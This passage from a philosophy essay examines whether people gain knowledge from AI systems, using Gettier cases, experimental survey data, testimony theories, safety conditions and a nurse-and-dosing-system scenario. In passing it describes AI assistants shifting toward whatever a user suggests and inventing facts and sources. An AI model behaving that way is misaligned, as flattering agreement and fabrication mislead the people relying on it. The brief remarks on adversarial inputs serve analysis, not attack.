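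| It is fake, a thief takes it, but her grandmother once sewed a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| It is fake and nothing else happens, so her belief is false | 12% |

The failed theft made no statistically significant difference. A successful theft followed by a similar replacement lowered attributions of knowledge by 35 percentage points, and they fell by another 17 if the original stone was fake. Turri and colleagues conclude that luck affects people's judgements much more when it changes why a belief is true than when it only could have. Greco would predict roughly this result. As long as the thief fails, Emma is right because she bought a diamond and put it in her pocket.

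But the grandmother's diamond is hard for Greco to explain. Emma's abilities don't explain the replacement's presence any better when someone has just slipped it in than when her grandmother sewed it in long ago, yet attributions of knowledge were 16 to 19 points lower for the grandmother's diamond. Turri and colleagues had suspected that a very different replacement draws more attention to the fact that something was replaced. If that is the reason, people's judgments depend partly on where their attention is, but Greco's explanatory salience is not supposed to depend on attention.

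The effect of starting with a real diamond agrees with earlier work by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who distinguished *authentic* from merely *apparent* evidence. In one of their stories, Katie leaves her pen on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the pen, and another burglar absentmindedly leaves an identical one in its place. Katie's evidence that there is a pen on the table is authentic because she put one there. Starmans and Friedman found that people attributed knowledge in such a case about as often as in an ordinary one. Turri and colleagues found lower rates in similar cases. When an ecologist saw a squirrel, but it then left the area and another arrived, 66% of participants said he knew there was a squirrel there, compared with 88% when the first squirrel stayed. In a repeat with more participants, 54% attributed knowledge after a replacement.

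By this distinction, the nurse has authentic evidence in the lucky-source case, where the system read a correct entry, but only apparent evidence in the cancelling-errors case. We might therefore expect more people to say that she knows in the lucky-source case. The comparison is imperfect because the burglars and the thief change the facts that make a belief true, whereas the faults in the nurse's cases change only the system's answer.

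### Larger samples and other countries

The finding about failed threats has since become less clear. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 countries and regions with three stories. Each participant read one standard version, one lucky version and one in which the belief was false. In the lucky versions, someone correctly identifies a real thing surrounded by convincing lookalikes, as when they see the only real barn in a county of fake ones.

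| Story | Standard | Lucky | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel (a squirrel) | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald (a barn) | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma (a diamond) | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

According to the abstract, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the standard cases, but this is a ratio of odds, and the difference in percentages is smaller. The effect is about the same size as the one Turri and colleagues found in their squirrel story (81% against 67%), which they couldn't distinguish from chance with about 45 people per version. So failed threats probably lower attributions of knowledge, but by less than a change in why the belief is true.

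The choice of story affected participants' answers more than the luck did. Even in the standard version, only 35% said that Emma knew, about half the figure for Darrel. In the simplest version of the earlier diamond story, 90% had said that she knew. Participants also answered about 31% of the comprehension questions incorrectly, and Hall and colleagues excluded those responses.

Culture seems to affect judgements about knowledge less than philosophers once feared. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that people with Western backgrounds denied knowledge in Gettier cases more often than people with East Asian backgrounds. Hall and colleagues point out that this study was small and had no control conditions. Edouard Machery and colleagues later found that people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan all tended to deny knowledge in such cases, and suggested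 that humans share a core idea of knowledge that requires more than justified true belief. Their evidence is good for the stories they used, but they compared Gettier cases with entirely different stories rather than small variations of the same ones, so something other than luck could explain part of the difference.

Some disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Turri argues in *A conspicuous art* that laypeople clearly deny knowledge in a Gettier case when the experimenter probes their view effectively. Starmans and Friedman, however, accused Jennifer Nagel and colleagues of questioning people in a way that biased them towards denying knowledge. Blouw, Buckwalter and Turri propose in *Gettier Cases* that the label "Gettier case" be dropped because it covers such different examples. The experiment with Emma's stone supports them, since by some definitions five of its seven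 stories are Gettier cases, and rates of knowledge attribution in those five ranged from 19% to 83%.

None of these experiments fully tests Greco's prediction that the *same* people who cite something other than ability will deny knowledge. Hall and colleagues came closest by also asking whether the person was right through luck or ability. The difference in knowledge judgements between the standard and lucky versions didn't depend on the answer. This doesn't support Greco's prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, since people who cited luck could have denied knowledge more often in both versions, leaving the difference unchanged.

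### From squirrels to AI systems

Nobody in the stories about Darrel, Gerald and Emma relies on an AI system's testimony. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things, but not whether their users do. Among the philosophers, 11% said that the models of the time had knowledge and 54% said they didn't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they concerned much weaker models than today's.

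In the same survey, 62% of the philosophers agreed with a definition similar to Greco's, on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, and 47% agreed that knowledge is justified true belief. The second figure is surprisingly high, since Gettier's objection was more than sixty years old by then, but some may have been responding to a short statement without thinking of unusual cases.

Researchers could test this directly with the nurse's five cases. They could ask some participants what best explains her being right and others whether she knows the dose, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second. The hidden-helper case would be especially informative if one version made the engineer an official part of the service. The nurse would get the same figure in both versions, so any difference in participants' answers would show how much people care about where the reliability comes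 from.

### Ordinary judgments as evidence

Many philosophers think that a theory of knowledge should fit what people ordinarily say. Turri and colleagues quote J. L. Austin, who argued that a distinction that works well in everyday life must mark something real. Austin added that ordinary language is only "the first word" and that we can improve on it. Greco explains knowledge using the everyday sense of "because", so he has a further reason to take seriously the experimental evidence about how people use that word.

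The case against begins with Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that the purpose of naming a cause is to help us decide what to change. If so, Gardiner's objection about interests applies to causal judgments too. People's attributions of knowledge are also affected by things that seem irrelevant. In *Gettierized Knobe Effects* (2013), people attributed knowledge in Gettier cases more often when the believer was doing something harmful or blameworthy. It would be very odd if planning to misuse the dose could give the nurse knowledge of it.

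Popular judgments are sometimes wrong. Many people misjudge probabilities, and mathematicians don't revise probability theory to agree with them. But mathematicians can prove those people wrong, whereas philosophers have no comparable way to check who knows what. When nearly everyone agrees, as they do when Emma buys a real diamond and nothing else happens, a theory that contradicts them needs a very good argument. When a thief takes her diamond and someone secretly replaces it with another, 55% of people say that she knows, so any theory with a definite answer will contradict roughly half of the people asked.

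## Whose ability must explain the true belief, the user's or the AI system's?

In all five cases, the nurse gets the right dose just by choosing a well-tested source, typing a question and reading the figure. Any skill involved is the system's or the engineer's. This is a problem for Greco's view that people know something only when they are right because of their own abilities. Critics raised this problem well before people got answers from chatbots, using cases about ordinary conversation.

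### The visitor to Chicago

Jennifer Lackey presented the best-known of these cases in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). Morris has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident, correctly tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her at once. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is. But he is right because the passer-by knows the city, and his own abilities explain very little.

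*Knowledge and credit* (Lackey 2008) answers several replies. Wayne Riggs denied that Morris knows, since simply accepting what a random stranger says is "terrible epistemic practice". Greco argued that if Morris does know, he must be good at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and so deserves credit after all.

Lackey agrees that Morris needs some judgment. He wouldn't know where the tower was if he would also have believed someone who was obviously drunk, or who told him it was in France. But this judgment explains only why he avoided absurd answers. If Greco means that Morris could tell an honest local from a convincing liar or a person with no sense of direction, hardly anyone could meet the standard. You can't tell whether the woman next to you on a plane is lying about her name, and a student in a first physics course can't assess the teacher. Under that standard, we would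 have to say that people learn far less from each other than they seem to.

Greco and Riggs also suggested that Morris and the passer-by could share the credit. But people in Gettier cases contribute something too. *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* (Ólafsson 2025) gives an example that closely matches the cancelling-errors case. Bob asks his doctor, Alice, what is wrong with him. Years ago she mixed up two pages of a textbook, so she takes the symptoms of condition Y for those of condition X. Bob has X, but his symptoms are very unusual and look like those of Y. Alice therefore tells him that he has X, and he believes her. Bob was at least as sensible to trust his doctor as Morris was to trust a passer-by. If sensible trust earns Morris enough credit for knowledge, it seems to earn Bob enough as well, but Bob doesn't know that he has X.

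### How Greco changed his account

By 2012, Greco accepted that his early account, which required ability to be salient in explaining the true belief, faced a dilemma. If the believer's ability must be the *most* important part of the explanation, Morris doesn't know where the tower is, and someone who reads a thermometer doesn't know the temperature. If ability need only be *an* important part, people in many Gettier cases will count as knowing. In *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, Vaesen (2011) made reliance on external aids such as thermometers a separate objection to credit theories.

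Greco therefore stopped asking how much ability contributes. On his 2012 account, a person's ability must contribute to her having a true belief in a way that would regularly serve people's needs for information. He took the idea from Edward Craig, who held that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. Asking a sensible-looking adult for directions regularly works. But when a friend lies about a Ford, nobody could depend on another man's car to make the resulting belief true.

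This gives good verdicts in several of the nurse's cases. Nobody could depend on a second fault to halve a wrong figure, or on a draw that succeeds one time in five. In the hidden-helper case, however, the nurse regularly gets what she needs by asking the system, so she seems to know. Greco might accept that she does, because he judges abilities relative to a person's practical environment. In one of his examples, you have to fetch a shovel from a barn on a working farm. There are fake barns in the area, but none on the farm, and you will never come across them. Greco says you know that the building ahead is a barn. The nurse's practical environment could similarly include the engineer for as long as he is at work.

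The lucky-source case shows a weakness in Greco's new account, because the verdict depends on how we describe ability's contribution. Reading a good database correctly would regularly serve the nurse's needs, but relying on a routing fault to find it would not. The account therefore faces a version of the generality problem. It also comes close to the safety condition, since a person using an ability that regularly leads to the truth would not easily go wrong.

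Greco, in *The Transmission of Knowledge*, traces his interest in testimony to Lackey's objection. His later answer to it distinguishes two ways of coming to know. People *generate* knowledge with their own abilities, as when someone sees a sheep in front of her. They *transmit* it when one person tells another something, and then the success belongs to both of them acting together. As Ólafsson sets out the account, a speaker transmits knowledge to a hearer when four conditions hold:

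1. The speaker knows the proposition.
2. The speaker asserts it, intending to share that knowledge with the hearer.
3. The hearer understands and shares this intention.
4. They act together to carry it out.

This distinguishes Morris from Bob, because the passer-by knows where the tower is and shares that knowledge with Morris, whereas Alice has no knowledge of Bob's condition to share. But Ólafsson objects that people often learn things without sharing the speaker's intention. If someone spoils a film by telling you that a character dies, you learn this even though you didn't want to know. Greco could count this as cooperation in a very weak sense, but then almost any remark that someone understands would qualify, and it would no longer be clear why such cooperation should earn the hearer any credit.

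The first three conditions also require mental states that an AI system may not have. If the system can't know anything or intend to share knowledge, it can't transmit knowledge in Greco's sense. But the nurse could still learn the dose by using the system as she would use a thermometer, which would generate knowledge rather than transmit it.

### Sosa on instruments and shared competence

Ernest Sosa's account of such knowledge has two main conditions, which *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) applies to AI. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some proper basis for assuming that it is, such as past experience or other people's word. The nurse has a proper basis in all five cases. In the cancelling-errors case, the instrument is not reliable, at least if we count the corrupted entry as part of the situation.

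Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that Sosa's first condition is too strict because no instrument is perfectly accurate, not even an atomic clock. Iizuka replies that a person who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about 1:55. A small error doesn't threaten that belief. This reply could also apply to a dosing system that rounds 40.2 mg to 40 mg, but an entry of 80 mg is not an approximation of 40 mg.

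Sosa also answers the dilemma about credit. He holds that a belief can be knowledge when its correctness only *partly* manifests the believer's own competence, provided that it fully manifests a larger competence that she shares in. Morris and the passer-by have such a competence between them, because she knows the city and he can understand and sensibly accept what she tells him. Bob and Alice don't manifest one, because Alice's part failed and luck made up for it. On this view, it doesn't matter how small the user's share is, as long as the rest of the work is also competent. To assess the nurse's belief, we therefore have to look inside the system, as we did when we applied Greco's evidence rule to the whole chain of causes.

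The user's share can still vary a great deal. Iizuka models it by supposing that a system's statements are true with probability *a*, and that a user correctly judges whether to believe or ignore each one with probability *b*. The probability that a statement she believes is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the system is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements she believes will be true. Her own ability then explains much of her success. But if she can't tell true statements from false ones at all, *b* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to *a*, so her judgment adds nothing. The nurse would probably notice that a dose of 4,000 mg was wrong, but not one of 80 mg. For most wrong doses she is close to the second case, and her main contribution is choosing the system. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knows how well people can filter AI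 output, partly because its errors may lack the signs that people look for in human speech.

### Four models of learning from AI

The UC Irvine conference program lists four of Greco's models of learning from generative AI but doesn't apply them to cases, so the verdicts in this table are extrapolations.

| Model | Whose ability counts | Cancelling errors | Hidden helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| External instrument | The nurse's, in choosing and reading a reliable instrument | No knowledge | Knowledge, if the engineer counts as part of the instrument |
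| Artificial agent | The system's as informant and the nurse's as hearer | No knowledge | No knowledge from the system, which produced 15 mg |
| Extended agent | The nurse's, with the system as part of her own mind | No knowledge | No knowledge, unless the engineer is part of her mind too |
| Group agent | That of the group to which the nurse and the system belong | No knowledge | Knowledge, if the engineer belongs to the group |

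The cancelling errors get the same verdict on every model, because no combination of the abilities involved explains the correct figure. As an instrument, the system resembles the stopped clock, and as an agent it resembles Alice. If it is part of the nurse's own mind, the two faults are like two slips of her own, as if she misremembered the limit as 80 mg and then halved it because she wrongly thought that it covered two days. Treating the nurse and the system as a group doesn't help either if the members' abilities don't explain the figure.

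In the hidden-helper case, the verdict depends on what counts as the source of the answer. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine, had a human player hidden inside. Spectators who expected it to play well were right about the whole device, though wrong about how it worked. If the nurse's instrument is everything behind her screen, it includes the engineer and is very reliable, and her year of experience with it gives her reason to trust it.

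It is harder to count the engineer's ability as part of the explanation when the AI system is an agent. Suppose a friend writes to you that the limit is 15 mg, and a stranger at the post office changes the figure to 40 mg, which is correct. Your belief is true, but not because your friend knew the limit. The stranger knew it, and so does the engineer, who wants the nurse to have the right figure. But on Greco's account, he can transmit that knowledge to her only if she understands and shares his intention, and she has never heard of him.

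If different technologies call for different models, as Greco suggests, we would naturally treat a program that looks up one figure as an instrument, and a system that first asks about the patient's kidneys as more like an informant. But without a rule for choosing between models, we could pick whichever gives the verdict we want, which is what Conee and Feldman warned reliabilists against. This worry doesn't arise in the cancelling-errors case, because the verdict there is the same whichever model we choose.

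### Can a source that knows nothing pass on knowledge?

The artificial-agent model seems to require that the system know the dose, but Lackey argues that informants can pass on knowledge they lack. In her example, Stella, a devout creationist, teaches a fourth-grade class. She believes evolutionary theory is false but recognizes that the scientific evidence supports it, and she thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her students that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. They seem to know it, but Stella doesn't, because knowing something requires believing it. As Iizuka reports, Lackey concludes that a speaker's testimony has to be reliable but the speaker doesn't have to know what she says.

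The opposing view is a *counter-closure principle*. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio discusses a version for testimony, on which a hearer can know something solely on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it too. This is appealing because testimony seems to pass knowledge along without creating any, and nobody can pass along what she doesn't have. The principle implies that if AI systems know nothing, no user can know anything solely on their word, even when they work perfectly.

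These consequences might not apply to the nurse, because her belief also rests on her own checks. If Hume's followers are right that hearers always need such independent reasons, then nobody knows anything solely on a speaker's word, and the principle may never apply.

Defenders of the principle can weaken it so that only the first person in a chain of speakers has to know. Paul Faulkner gives this kind of answer to Stella's case. She passes on what scientists know, so her students' knowledge comes from the scientists. The same answer could be given for a dosing system that repeats what pharmacologists have established. But it isn't enough for the first speaker to know. In the cancelling-errors case, the pharmacologists also knew the correct limit, but the corrupted table broke the connection between what they knew and what the nurse read.

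Peter Graham's fossil case suggests that it isn't necessary either. In Ólafsson's retelling, a creationist teacher has become a near expert on fossils. On a field trip she finds one that proves ancient humans lived in the area, which nobody had known before. She tells her students so without believing it herself. If they learn this from her, they gain knowledge that nobody earlier in the chain had. Stephen Wright replied that she can still pass on her *justification*, the good reasons she has but doesn't accept. J. Adam Carter and Clayton Littlejohn doubted that reasons are available to someone who would reject the conclusion. Ólafsson proposes that the chain need only include an achievement smaller than knowledge, such as the teacher's skilled contact with the facts about the fossil.

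AI systems may be in the same position as this teacher. Baggio points out that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold worked out protein structures that biologists had long been unable to determine, so it wasn't repeating anything a scientist had said. His main example is less convincing. A medical system suggests that a man with years of unexplained pain and weakness may have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors confirm the diagnosis, and Baggio says they based their beliefs solely on the system's outputs. But the test result gives them evidence of their own. The example would be a better test of counter-closure if the doctors believed the diagnosis before running the test.

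Baggio borrows two replies from Lackey to the objection that Stella and the AI system are mere conduits. The first is that the author of Stella's textbook might not have believed in evolution either, yet students could still learn from the book. The second is that if Stella had believed what she taught, we would readily credit her with helping her students learn it, so denying her that credit just because she doesn't believe it begs the question. The first reply is stronger because it stops us from tracing the students' knowledge to the textbook's author, the obvious candidate, though a defender of the objection could still trace it to the scientists whose work the author used.

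Baggio's account of when a false premise spoils an inference also helps with the nurse's case. A man reads 2:58 p.m. on his watch and concludes he isn't late for a meeting at 7 p.m. It is 2:57, but he still knows he isn't late. If he discovered the error, he could fall back on the belief that it was *about* 2:58, which would support the same conclusion. Lehrer would have no similar belief to fall back on if he discovered that Nogot owned no Ford.

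If the nurse in the lucky-source case learned about the routing fault, she could still rely on the entry in the better database. In the cancelling-errors case, learning that the table said 80 mg would leave her with no reason to believe 40 mg. The hidden-helper case is in between. She could rely on the engineer's correction, but only after learning that he existed, whereas the man with the watch already had everything he needed.

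### Is an AI system's answer testimony?

Some philosophers think the comparison with Stella fails because an AI system doesn't tell anyone anything. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base their argument on Robert Brandom's theory of assertion. On this theory, a person who asserts something takes responsibility for it, which includes being ready to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, doesn't really mean it. They add that machines can't be responsible for what they do. Nobody can sensibly punish a machine, for example, or recognize remorse in it. They conclude that a machine can't take responsibility for what it says, so its outputs are not testimony.

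Sparrow and Flenady also conclude, more strongly, that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong, because smoke is a good reason to believe there is a fire even though nobody vouches for it. The system's good record is also evidence about its next figure, whether or not anyone at the hospital accepts responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady have a better case if they mean that she can't hold the system to its answer, as she could a pharmacist.

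In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) starts from trust instead of responsibility. We trust a parachute by relying on it, but trusting a person involves more than reliance. You may rely on a careless tax adviser because you know his boss audits his work, yet you don't trust him. You are disappointed if a parachute fails, whereas a person you trusted can betray you. Pritchard holds that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what she says. By this standard, even Stella is untrustworthy. Her students can and should rely on what she teaches, but they would feel betrayed if they found out she believed none of it.

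According to Pritchard, generative AI can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand its own outputs. It has learned to mimic human reasoning from huge amounts of human writing, and he thinks it is more like a thermometer than a liar in this respect, since liars have beliefs. He argues separately, on grounds of safety, that people shouldn't trust it even as they would trust an object. But learning by imitation doesn't show that a system lacks understanding, since children learn to speak partly by imitating adults. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent, and the question remained open at the UC Irvine conference. Peter Graham's talk examined an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Yunlong Cao argued that a program's own steps always explain its output best, so there is no need to attribute a mind to it.

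Philosophers who defend AI testimony can grant that AI systems have no beliefs. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) argues that the usual theories were designed for human speakers and assume that a testifier has intentions, can be judged rational and responsible, and can be an object of trust. He doesn't claim that chatbots meet these standards, but proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", which applies when the content is a proposition, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it seems to the user like something a person might say. This concept excludes the hidden-helper case because the engineer wrote the figure that the nurse read.

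Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, thinks that AI testimony needs no special intermediate category and defends it with an argument about deception. Billy Wheeler had earlier proposed that a testifier is anything that can deceive or withhold information as the situation requires. Iizuka doubts that ordinary chatbots can do this. Even if some can, this ability seems a strange qualification for a good source, though it would explain why people are more wary of informants than of thermometers.

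Iizuka shifts attention from the system to the user. A user who takes an answer at face value regards the system as a testifier, while one who interprets it, like the position of a needle, regards the system as an instrument. The same person can do both with the same system. The nurse takes "40 mg" at face value. A colleague who knew that the system always doubled its doses would read "80 mg" and conclude that the limit was 40 mg. She would be using a faulty system as an instrument, and could learn the limit from its false answer.

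### What the dispute changes for the nurse

In three of the five cases, it makes no difference whether we call the answer testimony. A thermometer that is right only because two faults cancel is no better a source than a doctor who is right for the same reason. In the lucky-sample case, neither an ignorant informant nor an instrument that shows a random reading gives the nurse knowledge. In the lucky-source case, an informant who consults a good book and an instrument that reads a good database both seem able to give her knowledge.

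Some theories hold that AI systems cannot give knowledge because they lack beliefs or responsibility. These theories don't help to distinguish true answers given during a fault from those given in normal operation, because the system lacks beliefs and responsibility in both cases.

The shortcut case is different. Many good instruments rely on a stand-in for what they measure. A mercury thermometer indicates temperature by the length of a column, and we accept this because mercury expands with heat in a regular way. Tablet size has no such connection to a safe dose. A user who thinks of the system as an instrument might still be satisfied with its good record, but she would expect more of an informant. If a pharmacist admitted to judging doses by the size of the tablet, we would say he didn't know the safe doses, however often he was right.

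Edward Mark's proposal at the UC Irvine conference makes this difference precise. He suggests that a language model can report what an authority would say. A user is justified in believing a claim on this basis if the authority has asserted it, the model reliably reports the content of these assertions, and the user justifiably believes that it does. The shortcut system fails this test even when its answer is true, because it isn't reporting anyone's view about the drug. The lucky-source system reports the database correctly and could pass. But Mark's conditions don't cover new results like AlphaFold's, because no authority has asserted them yet.

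In the hidden-helper case, the nurse's source depends on whether she is reading an instrument or being told something. If she is reading an instrument, the engineer can be part of it. If she is being told something, the teller is presumably the engineer, because he knows the dose and chose the figure. She would then be trusting the wrong party, like a client who trusts a careless tax adviser without knowing that the adviser's boss audits his work. Both the client's tax return and the nurse's dose are still reliably correct. If she learned about the engineer, she could reasonably keep using the service, but only while he was at work.

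## Could the answer easily have been false?

The nurse can count on the engineer's corrections only while he is at work, so it matters how easily he might have been away. Under the safety condition for knowledge, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong on this occasion, however often her source is right.

### Safety and sensitivity

Philosophers make "could not easily" more precise by talking about possible worlds, which are ways that everything might have been. A world is near ours if little would have to change to bring it about. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, starts from the following definition. Suppose S truly believes P on a certain basis. The belief is safe if and only if

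in nearby worlds where S believes P on the same basis, P is true.

Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false beliefs in nearby worlds. Pritchard allows none in the nearest worlds but tolerates some in worlds a little further off, because he thinks luck comes in degrees. A man is luckier to be alive if a sniper's bullet misses him by inches than if it misses him by several feet. The passer-by's belief about the time, based on the stopped clock, fails both versions.

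An older rival, Robert Nozick's *sensitivity* condition (1981), requires that S would not have believed P by the same method if P had been false. We apply it by looking only at the nearest world in which P is false.

A belief can be safe without being sensitive, or the reverse, even though the two conditions sound equivalent. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed, and a few moments later he believes that the bag is in the basement. His belief is safe, and he seems to know. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief isn't sensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses a case of Goldman's in which the opposite happens. Mary takes her temperature with a bad thermometer, which happens to show the right figure, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature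 is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it isn't safe, because she could easily have read a wrong figure.

Ernie's case is a serious problem for sensitivity, because most of what we know about things we can't currently see rests on similar grounds. A nurse with a good dosing system could be in the same position. Perhaps the nearest world in which the limit isn't 40 mg is one where the manufacturer lowered it last week and the database hasn't been updated. She would then fail Nozick's test even when nothing has actually gone wrong.

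### Lottery tickets and fake barns

Pritchard's main example of a reliable but unsafe belief involves a lottery with odds of a million to one. After the draw, Lottie concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost. Luttie concludes the same about hers after reading the result in a reliable newspaper. Both are right, but only Luttie seems to know. This is puzzling, because newspapers surely misprint results more often than once in a million.

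Pritchard explains the difference by how much would have to change for Lottie and Luttie to be wrong. Lottie would be wrong if a few colored balls had fallen differently. For Luttie to be wrong, a careful employee would have to mistype the numbers and several conscientious copy-editors would all have to miss the mistake. So a very improbable error can require less change than a more probable one.

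Goldman's fake-barn case (1976) shows how surroundings can make a belief unsafe. A man driving among convincing papier-mâché barn façades happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is good, but he could easily have been looking at a façade.

The verdict is less secure than the one about Lottie. In the replication by Hall and colleagues, half the participants said that a person in this position knows. The verdict also depends on details, such as whether the nearest façade is within walking distance. Williamson accepts that safety can't settle such cases independently. He thinks that whether we count an error as close depends partly on whether we are already inclined to say the person knows.

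### Answers that could not have been different

Suppose you have no calculator and toss a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The toss leads you to believe the first claim, which is true. Your belief could not have been false, because 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible world. It is therefore safe on the definition above, but you don't know that 42 × 17 = 714.

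The usual remedy is to ask whether the same method could easily have led you to a *different* belief that is false. The coin could just as easily have landed the other way and led you to believe the second claim, so your belief fails this test. Pritchard and Williamson both accept a test of this kind, and Williamson extends it to similar beliefs formed on a similar basis. So when a language model gives the right answer to a mathematical question, we should ask whether it could easily have given a wrong one, even though the right answer itself could not have been false.

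We need the broader test for drug doses as well. No small change in the hospital would alter the drug's 40 mg limit, so the nurse's belief that the limit is 40 mg is true in all nearby worlds, even when the system picked the figure at random. But in that case she could easily have believed it was 20 mg or 80 mg. Vandenburgh defines safety for machine learning more narrowly, considering only similar situations in which the algorithm gives the same output. That definition works for X-rays, because the next patient with the same diagnosis may be healthy, but it would count every correct answer about a dose limit as safe.

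### Pritchard's argument against trusting generative AI

In his 2026 paper, Pritchard uses safety to argue that nobody gains knowledge just by trusting generative AI. He doesn't dispute that it is usually accurate. His argument has four steps:

1. Trusting something involves relying on it, and this is appropriate only if the thing could not easily let you down. Imagine a parachute that opens 99% of the time but is so badly designed that it nearly fails on every jump. It is reliable in the statistical sense, but nobody should trust it.
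2. Knowledge also requires safety, as the lottery shows. An unsafe source can't give knowledge to someone who has no other basis for her belief.
3. Generative AI is unsafe. It sometimes invents facts, and even sources to support them, and then usually withdraws them as soon as the user objects. Pritchard infers that it was neither confused nor lying. He adopts Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" for this lack of concern with truth. The systems produce mostly true statements because they imitate experts, but the same process can easily produce false ones.
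4. Trusting generative AI is therefore not a route to knowledge, though people can still learn things with its help if they have independent support.

The first two steps are plausible, but the parachutes in a store could be 99% reliable in very different ways. Every parachute might have a weak cord that fails on one jump in 100, or 99 might be flawless and one might have no cord. In the second case, a skydiver wearing a flawless parachute isn't relying on anything fragile, although she might worry about how easily she could have picked the one without a cord. To apply the example to AI, we need to know whether every answer has a small chance of being wrong or the errors are concentrated in particular questions.

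The third step is the weakest. A source that is indifferent to truth can still be safe if something else ties its output to the facts, as heat controls the mercury in a good thermometer. A quick retraction also reveals little about the original answer, because AI assistants tend to shift towards whatever a user suggests and might withdraw a true answer as readily as a false one.

Pritchard also points out that two images can look identical to us while a system describes one correctly and the other absurdly. He cites a 2019 paper in which Su and colleagues changed the output of image classifiers by altering a single pixel. This is good evidence about the classifiers of the time but weak evidence about the generative systems people were using by 2026.

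### Shortcuts and shifted data

Vandenburgh's argument is narrower and easier to test, because it identifies particular ways a model's output could easily have been wrong. One is that the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull photographed over water. We can test whether the water determined its answer by replacing the gull with a warbler and keeping the background. If the model still answers "gull", its correct answer about the original picture was unsafe. The Covid detector did worse on a similar test, in which researchers combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays.

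Using an irrelevant feature doesn't always make an answer unsafe, however. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. So y affects the calculation but can never change the answer, and the model is always right.

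A change in the surroundings can also make an answer unsafe. Suppose a detector distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. This weakness hardly matters in a town without SARS. But in a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis of Covid is unsafe, because the detector could easily have tested a SARS patient and given the same diagnosis. The detector works the same way in both places, just as the driver's eyes work as well as before when he enters the area with the façades.

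### Doctored images and strange errors

Nikolaj Pedersen reaches a conclusion close to Pritchard's by considering *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a system go wrong. In a talk at the UC Irvine conference, he argued that many true beliefs based on AI violate safety because of such inputs and so aren't knowledge. In an earlier talk, *AI as a pathway to knowledge?* (Pedersen 2025), he had argued that reliability and truth are not enough and that a further condition has to exclude highly inaccurate inputs.

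Vandenburgh would say that this exaggerates how close the errors are. Two images can have almost identical pixels even though it would take a great deal to turn one situation into the other. If a patient stands a few centimeters to the left, most of the pixels may change, but the situation is nearly the same. A hacker who replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's creates a very different situation from the one in which the Covid patient was X-rayed, even though the two images are identical. Vandenburgh concludes that vulnerability to attack threatens knowledge only where attacks are reasonably likely. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can know that they are looking at zebras even though someone could fool them by dressing a mule as one.

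A theorem gives another reason not to require that an answer stay the same under every small change. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that classifies pictures of digits. Suppose we trust its answer "2" only if, whenever it calls a picture a 2, it also calls every picture within some fixed distance a 2. Suppose too that we can turn any realistic picture into any other through a series of realistic pictures, each within that distance of the last. If the model calls the first picture a 2, it must call the next one a 2 as well, and so on, even if the series ends with a picture of a 7. So it must call either every realistic picture a 2 or none of them. Any useful classifier therefore has borderline inputs, where a tiny change alters the answer, and what matters is whether the actual input is one of them.

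Vandenburgh's reply works well against deliberate attacks, but some bizarre errors happen without an attacker. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, define a *strange error* as one that results from a change in the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong. In the famous example, a classifier reported a gibbon with 99% probability when given a photograph of a panda that had been slightly altered to fool it. But researchers have also collected ordinary, unaltered photographs from the internet that cause radical errors.

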